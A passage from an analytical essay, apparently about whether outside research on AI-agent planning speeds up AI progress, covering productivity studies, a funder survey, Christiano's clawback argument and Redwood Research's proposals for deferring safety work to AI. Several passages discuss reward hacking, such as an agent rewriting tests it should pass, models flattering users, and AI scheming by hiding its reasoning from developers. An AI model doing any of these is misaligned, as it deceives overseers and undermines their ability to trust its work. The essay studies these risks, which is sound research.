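Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's own estimates, which proved unreliable in the first trial. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected a difference, because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building an interactive dashboard. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the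 smallest gains of any group.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest self-reported or vendor-reported gains and the lowest independently measured effects. Some of the gap arises because the studies measured different things.

These trials tested for effects of 20 percent or more, but an outside planning method may change research speed by only 1 percent. In METR's first trial, the margin of error was about 18.5 percentage points either way. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting this one to a single point would take about 340 times as many tasks, or 84,000. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, paying the developers alone would cost $25 million. That is more than a university could afford, but less than Anthropic spends each day on training, research and its own use of Claude.

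### From faster coding to faster research

Good data on coding still leaves the step from coding to research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more research this meant. In his simplest model, a researcher who produces $M$ times as much code, and spent a share $\beta$ of their time coding before AI, becomes more productive by a factor of

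$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With $M$ = 8 and $\beta$ = 0.5, the estimated speedup is 2.83. Kwa tried a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking about what to try next, and the estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. That stability is partly a coincidence, because the main source of sensitivity to this assumption vanishes when output rises by a factor of about 7.4, close to the factor of eight that Anthropic reported.

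The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa kept it at half for simplicity and wrote that a fuller analysis should vary it. A share of 30 percent gives a factor of 1.9, and 70 percent gives 4.3. AI may also write longer code to do the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines, a rough figure from METR's first trial, Kwa's more detailed model gives a factor of about 1.8 to 2.1. He settled on about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. These figures all measure researchers' own productivity. Research also needs chips, and one proposed adjustment for this reduces the 2.83 to an overall speedup of 1.77.

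The published count of merged code is therefore consistent with anything from less than a doubling of researchers' output to more than a quadrupling. This range doesn't separate out the gain from better planning.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that gains in coding productivity at ordinary companies didn't fully translate into more software. They studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. If an outside planning method lets agents write more code, much of the extra code might therefore end up waiting for review. If it helps them catch mistakes before submitting, it could speed up a lab by more than a coding test would suggest.

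### Asking thirty people instead

Funders have to make decisions before anyone can settle the speedup estimates. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wanted to invite proposals for benchmarks that test language-model agents on realistic tasks, and for other studies of what language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to speed up AI somewhat, since it might reveal commercial uses or help developers improve their systems. She thought the benefits of a better shared understanding of AI's capabilities would outweigh the harm from this speedup.

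Cotra was worried about what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If any of a dozen funders can start a project alone, the most optimistic one will, even if the other eleven are right that it does harm. She sent a short account of the risks and benefits to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and asked whether the project would be good or bad on balance. She didn't try to calculate the speedup in days.

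| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| Did not reply | 17 |

A majority, 25 of the 47, would still have been in favour even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed. But the answers were less settled than the totals suggest, since 11 of the 30 who replied had first felt torn. Habryka, who leaned positive, said it depended on the grants. He thought a $5 million project to train frontier models on many game environments would be bad, but that projects costing less than about $1 million would probably be good. Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", worried that tests could give a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous results.

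One critic objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had chosen the respondents herself, her email opened by saying what she wanted to launch, and the survey wasn't anonymous. She had a lot of influence over funding in the field, so some respondents may have had reason not to annoy her. She disclosed that she was married to Christiano, one of the respondents, and ruled out applications from ARC Evals, the part of his organisation that later became METR.

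A secret ballot run by somebody else would deal with most of these objections, but it wouldn't help if the respondents shared a mistaken view. That is a real possibility in a small field where people read each other's work. Cotra had tried to include people from different schools of thought, and 25 of the 30 rated their views as mostly or entirely their own. But the two groups of experts who forecast METR's first trial also came from different fields, and their average forecasts were one percentage point apart and wrong about the direction. The survey was worth doing as a check on a single funder's enthusiasm, but it can't show whether the speedup from agent benchmarks is an hour or a month because nobody was asked to estimate it.

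### Records that would narrow the range

The most useful missing data are the dates when labs had ideas. Suppose an independent auditor picked 50 published planning papers at random and searched a lab's messages, code and experiment logs for evidence of each idea from before the paper was published. The auditor could publish only the counts, for example that the lab already had 20 of the ideas working, had written down another 15 and showed no trace of the rest. The papers could not have given the lab a head start on the first 20. A note that nobody followed up is weaker evidence, since the paper may have persuaded the lab to try the idea.

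For the 15 ideas with no trace, publication ended the lab's search, so the logs can't show how long it would have taken. Ideas that labs keep secret from each other could help estimate this. If one lab wrote down an idea in February and a rival wrote down the same one in June, and neither published, the rival took four months to find an idea that could already be found. An auditor with access to both labs' records could collect many such gaps. The sample would have to include ideas that only one lab has found so far, with the waiting time to date as a minimum, or the gaps would look too short. Gossip and staff who change jobs would also shorten some gaps. Still, this would replace a guess about lead times with a distribution, at least for the kind of ideas that labs come up with.

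Labs could also learn more about research speed. METR recommends that they ask about the value of work instead of its speed, and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. It also suggests taking AI tools away from randomly chosen workers for a month. Kwa notes that records of how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would help constrain his model. Unlike people, agents can't refuse to work without a planning method. To test one in isolation, a lab could turn it on for a random half of its agents' research tasks and compare the results that people later judge useful.

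## Is time lost to faster progress now regained later?

Suppose a lab ran that experiment and found that an outside method had put its agents ten days ahead. Powerful AI might still arrive less than ten days sooner, because the labs might have made some of the same improvements quickly later. Christiano made this argument in 2023, when he defended publishing test results for language-model agents even though the details might help people build better ones. He thought speeding up agents would reduce preparation time by less than it seemed to, and might even be good on balance.

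### How an early gain slows later progress

An overhang is capability that existing models could show with a small further investment. Christiano thought agents might have one in 2023, if companies were neglecting them in favour of larger models. He called the easy improvements not yet made "dry tinder". Once agents began to earn money, companies would rush to make these improvements and push AI forward abruptly. Anyone who made some of them early would leave fewer for the rush.

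Clawback is the share of a speedup that slower progress later cancels out. Suppose that, without outside work, agents able to run an office would arrive in January 2028 and dangerously powerful AI in January 2030 (both dates are invented). If outside work brings the office agents forward by ten days but the dangerous AI by only five, the clawback is 0.5. People then have ten fewer days to prepare before the office agents arrive, and five more days between those agents and the dangerous AI.

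Christiano guessed 0.5 for work on agents, and was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also expected some of the time lost to extra spending on chips to be regained later. If labs buy every available chip this year, next year's models will improve quickly, but the next improvement has to wait until the manufacturer makes more chips, and the one after that until it builds new factories.

The single planning method traced earlier has a clawback near the top of his range. It put a lab's agents ten days ahead for 120 days, and their help with research added 1.2 days to the lead. When the lab would have had the method anyway, it loses the ten days but keeps the 1.2, so the clawback is 10/11.2, or about 0.89. The 1.2-day figure already excludes the ten days, so applying the clawback to it would count the loss twice.

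### What a later day is worth

With a clawback of 0.5, each day of speedup still brings powerful AI half a day closer, so Christiano's argument also needs later days to be worth more than present ones. He guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because more people will be working on the risks and they will be able to study failures in systems like the ones they fear. He also thought governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. For policy, he considered a day in 2023 far better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

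The value of one day of speedup, measured in present days of preparation, is then

$$V = -1 + vc$$

where $c$ is the clawback and $v$ is the value of a later day. Christiano's central guesses give −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the speedup does neither good nor harm. The ends of his range for clawback give −1 and +0.8.

| A later day is worth | Clawback 0 | Clawback 0.5 | Clawback 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 present day | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
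| 2 present days | −1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 4 present days | −1 | +1 | +2.6 |

The sign depends on whether $vc$ is greater than 1, and nobody has measured $v$ or $c$. Replacing Christiano's 0.5 and 2 with 0.4 and 1.5 gives −0.4, and it's hard to see what evidence would show which pair is better.

Christiano thinks the effect of AI doing much of the later safety research cancels out, though it might seem to make later days worth far more than two present ones. If AI doubles the speed of all research, each later day is worth twice as much, but making up the same lost progress takes only half as many days.

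Some people who plan for AI risk want extra time late in AI development. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A, a scenario in which countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI already outperforms top human experts. That supports Christiano's view that time at that late stage is valuable, though it doesn't show that anyone should give up time now to get it.

Christiano thought that faster AI progress in general had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3, but that agents were an unusually favourable case. Conjecture, his main opponent in this exchange, agreed that faster progress had once been beneficial but put the turning point closer to GPT-2.

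### What has changed since 2023

Labs now spend heavily on training agents, so the rush of money has largely arrived. Christiano had noted in a footnote that less of the time lost to faster progress is regained later in heavily funded areas than in neglected ones, which have more room to expand.

He reasoned that clawback must average zero across everything that drives AI progress, because if every part of the process ran one day early, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day early. Some parts must therefore have a negative clawback, meaning that a day gained now brings powerful AI forward by more than a day. He thought this was true of better and more plentiful chips, but that all software research probably still had a positive clawback. On this reasoning, the clawback for outside planning research now is between zero and his old guess of 0.5.

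The labs' spending thus affects an outside group's impact in two opposite ways. The speedup is smaller, because the labs would soon have found the method, but less of that speedup comes back. With invented numbers:

| | Neglected field | Crowded field |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup now | 10 days | 1 day |
| Clawback | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Days given back later | 5 | 0.1 |
| Net value, if a later day is worth 2 | 0 | −0.8 present days |

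If only lost preparation time counts, the group in the crowded field does more harm even though it changes the dates much less. A small counterfactual impact is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

The value of a later day relative to a present day may also have fallen, because Christiano compared the future with 2023 and some of that future has already happened. If a day in 2026 is worth 1.5 days in 2023, a later day that he valued at two is worth only about 1.3 present days, and the clawback would have to be 0.75 to break even. If several more doublings are still ahead, the ratio could be as high as it was in 2023.

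Some overhang may remain. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment didn't follow their own plans, which suggests that existing models could do more if they were managed better. An outside group that fixed this would be taking an easy gain early. If the labs were about to fix it themselves, much of the time lost to the speedup would be regained later.

### Are agents built from readable steps safer?

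Christiano's favourable view of agents also depended on how people built them. In 2023, a typical agent was a program such as AutoGPT, which repeatedly asked a language model for the next step toward a goal. The model chose steps by predicting what a person would do, so it would tend to avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. Anyone could also read the steps. He added that a well-designed agent can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and he thought weaker models were less likely to learn to deceive the people training them.

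He thought such agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. An agent hacks its reward when it exploits how it is scored instead of doing the job, for example by rewriting the tests that its program is supposed to pass. He expected training on whole tasks to make at most a marginal difference to performance.

Labs have since invested heavily in that kind of training, as Habryka predicted. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, notes that recent frontier models show behaviour like reward hacking in a variety of real uses, and attributes it to bad feedback in training. One remedy would be to reward each step on its merits, regardless of the result, but Redwood thinks this alone wouldn't make AI capable enough for many purposes. It also thinks a system built from relatively weak language models is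 unlikely to work, particularly as an AI that people could trust with safety research. These are Redwood's judgements rather than experimental results.

Reward hacking in agents trained on whole tasks suggests that the labs mostly chose not to build agents from readable steps. Christiano's argument that such agents are safer therefore applies to less of what the labs now build, though the reward hacking doesn't refute it. His prediction that agents trained on whole tasks would still reason in readable steps has held up better. In a later exchange, one participant pointed out that language models struggle to link even two facts reliably without writing something down. Another replied that models answer most hard questions correctly without any written reasoning, and that odd passages had begun to appear in the reasoning of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

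An outside planning method therefore provides a safety benefit only if the lab's agents keep listing their candidate plans. If the lab uses those lists to train a model that no longer produces them, it still gets the speedup without that benefit.

### Do early gains compound?

Conjecture claims in its essay that early progress speeds up later progress, partly by attracting investment. If that effect is strong enough, clawback is negative even for planning methods, meaning that advancing them now loses more time later instead of regaining it.

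The essay illustrated this with an exponential curve, where a small upward shift early on made the curve reach the danger line much sooner. Critics pointed out that the "slight" shift in the drawing amounted to a third to a half of the time remaining, and that a lead measured in time doesn't grow on an exponential curve. A commenter who shared many of Conjecture's worries accepted this, but thought that progress might follow some other curve on which a lead does grow.

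Investment makes the lead grow only if early success raises research effort permanently. Suppose that agents arrive ten days early, two years before powerful AI, and attract enough investment to raise total research effort by 2 percent from then on. With effort tripling every year and a λ of 0.5, the earlier formula for a lasting increase adds 4.4 days to the lead by the time powerful AI arrives. Powerful AI then arrives 14.4 days sooner, and the clawback is −0.44. If each later day is worth two present ones, each day of speedup loses the equivalent of about 1.9 present days instead of none.

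That would be a serious loss, but the example assumes a large effect on investors. An increase of 2 percent is the low end of what Christiano was willing to accept for ChatGPT, and few planning papers will excite investors that much. Compounding is a better argument against a spectacular public demonstration than against an ordinary paper.

Christiano had heard the claim that momentum makes early gains grow, but said he hadn't seen anyone lay it out properly. He thought both theory and the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite. The only data in the exchange came from a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends. The researcher reported that large advances in AI and other technologies seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. On that evidence, a lead neither grows nor shrinks, so clawback is zero. The work was unpublished and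 very preliminary, and it covered technologies whose progress wasn't slowing down. The researcher's best guess was closer to a limited stock of possible advances, where taking one early leaves fewer for later.

Conjecture also doubts that the field was bound to end up scaling large language models. It argues that if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had attracted less attention, researchers might have settled on an approach that was easier to make safe. If so, an early success can do harm beyond speeding up progress, because it influences what researchers work on next. A planning paper published in 2026 poses less of this danger than early work did when the field was small and undecided.

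### Safety work that needs years in sequence

Nate Soares, who answered "no idea" in Cotra's survey, gives a reason to value present days as much as later ones. He imagines that making powerful AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves only 24, too few to finish the 25-year pieces, even if the faster progress somehow gets all 900 of the other person-years done.

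He thinks a large group can divide up the work of observing how present AI systems behave, but perhaps not the work of finding the right concepts for understanding minds and goals. He compares finding those concepts to developing general relativity, which required someone to spend years rebuilding basic ideas, and he thinks a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation to see past its first framework. He expects at most a handful of years between the first rudimentary general AI and catastrophe. Thousands of newly alarmed researchers could do a lot in that time, but they couldn't complete work that takes 25 consecutive years.

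Clawback still matters in this model. A two-year speedup with clawback $c$ costs $2(1-c)$ years overall, so the 25-year pieces can finish only if

$$26 - 2(1-c) \ge 25$$

which means that $c$ must be at least 0.5. Christiano's central guess would save the project with no time to spare, while a clawback of 0.4 would leave it about ten weeks short.

A ten-day speedup matters in this model only if the work would otherwise have finished with less than ten days to spare. Nobody knows how much time there will be to spare, but if the work is equally likely to finish at any point from ten years late to ten years early, losing ten days raises the chance of failure by about 0.14 percentage points. That is a tiny change, though Soares would say it is a great deal to risk for one planning method.

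One reply is that some slow work can't begin until better agents exist. Christiano's follow-up research on RLHF mostly failed on small models, and more years with those models wouldn't have helped much. If a three-year study needs agents that can work for weeks, getting those agents earlier lets the study start sooner, and any time regained later gives it longer to finish. Soares's objection applies most strongly to theoretical work that people can do today.

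AI might also do the slow thinking faster than people can. Redwood suggests that AIs as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people, which would cut work that takes people 25 years to ten months. This saving would come from the speed of each copy, and running thousands of copies wouldn't shorten the work further. Redwood also worries that on questions where nobody can check the answers, an AI might work for the equivalent of 30 years and make much less progress than people would.

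### Speeding up the abilities that safety research needs

That worry has led some people concerned about AI risk to consider deliberately making AI better at such work. Redwood expects that people may have to hand safety research over to AI in a hurry, and wants the AI that takes over to have no more general ability than the work requires. That AI would need to solve messy conceptual problems and make strategic decisions with little feedback. Redwood proposes improving these skills separately from general ability, so that AI can take over safety research before it becomes capable of more dangerous things, though some general acceleration may be unavoidable. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* starts from the related fear that AI will cause disaster through bad research rather than deliberate scheming, and suggests that this gives capabilities and safety researchers some of the same goals for improving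 AI.

Suppose a method brings automated safety research forward by 30 days and dangerous AI by 10. Safety researchers then have 20 more days of AI help before dangerous AI arrives. If the method brings both forward by 10 days, they get no extra help and everyone loses 10 days of preparation.

A critic argued in 2026 that the second outcome is more likely, because the same weaknesses hold back both kinds of research. Current AI reasons poorly about messy questions and is unreliable when it can't check its answers, and fixing either problem would help a lab build stronger models. Even techniques that look narrow can have wider effects. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their mathematics, and asking models to think step by step, which looked harmless, led to reasoning models. Planning seems especially hard to confine to safety. An agent that can keep a six-month safety project on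 track can probably do the same for a six-month project to build a more powerful agent, and the labs have far more chips for the latter.

The critic also doubts that a lack of ability will be what delays the handover. Current models flatter users and sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend, and better reasoning wouldn't make a model with those faults easier to trust. Larger models may become good at conceptual reasoning anyway, so the critic would rather work on fixing the faults.

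The critic adds that some safety researchers think outsiders could easily improve these abilities, because labs neglect them, but can't speed up AI in general, because labs have already found all the easy gains. Both can be true only if the abilities that help safety research are separate from those that help ordinary AI research. The same problem would weaken a planning group's claim that its work is valuable to safety but doesn't affect the pace of AI.

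A defender of Redwood's approach replies that better conceptual reasoning would only partly help an AI scheme, or secretly work against its developers, because scheming also requires hiding its thinking, which conceptual training needn't teach. If models reasoned better, a company could hand safety research to a weaker model, which is less likely to scheme and easier to test. But the company would have to stop at that model. The defender concedes that if the company keeps training until a fixed date, the improvement makes losing control more likely. Safety researchers outside the labs who publish a method for better reasoning can't make a company stop early because of it.

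### What each side would expect to see

| Claim | What researchers should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Early gains come back | After a burst of new planning methods, agents improve more slowly and return toward their earlier trend |
| Early gains compound | After such a burst, investment rises and agents move further and further above that trend |
| Later time is worth more | Safety researchers achieve more per month with newer agents, including results that older ones could not have produced |
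| Some safety work needs years in sequence | More staff and better agents hardly shorten work on the deepest problems |
| Safety abilities are separable | Training in conceptual reasoning helps safety research far more than ordinary AI research |

The first two rows are very hard to check for a single method, because a shift of a few days would be lost among the other changes in a lab's progress. An easier test would be to add planning methods that helped agents in 2024 to current agents. If a method that once raised success rates by ten percentage points now adds nothing, the labs have probably closed that gap. They may have found their own solution, in which case the temporary lead is gone, or they may have copied the published method. We would still need a lab's records to tell which.

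The last row is the easiest to test directly. A university could train one copy of an open model on philosophical and strategic arguments, leave another unchanged, and give both the same mix of safety and ordinary AI research tasks. The critic has said that examples of narrow improvements with no wider use would change their mind. Graders shouldn't know which copy did the work, and each task would need several graders because experts often disagree about what counts as good conceptual research.
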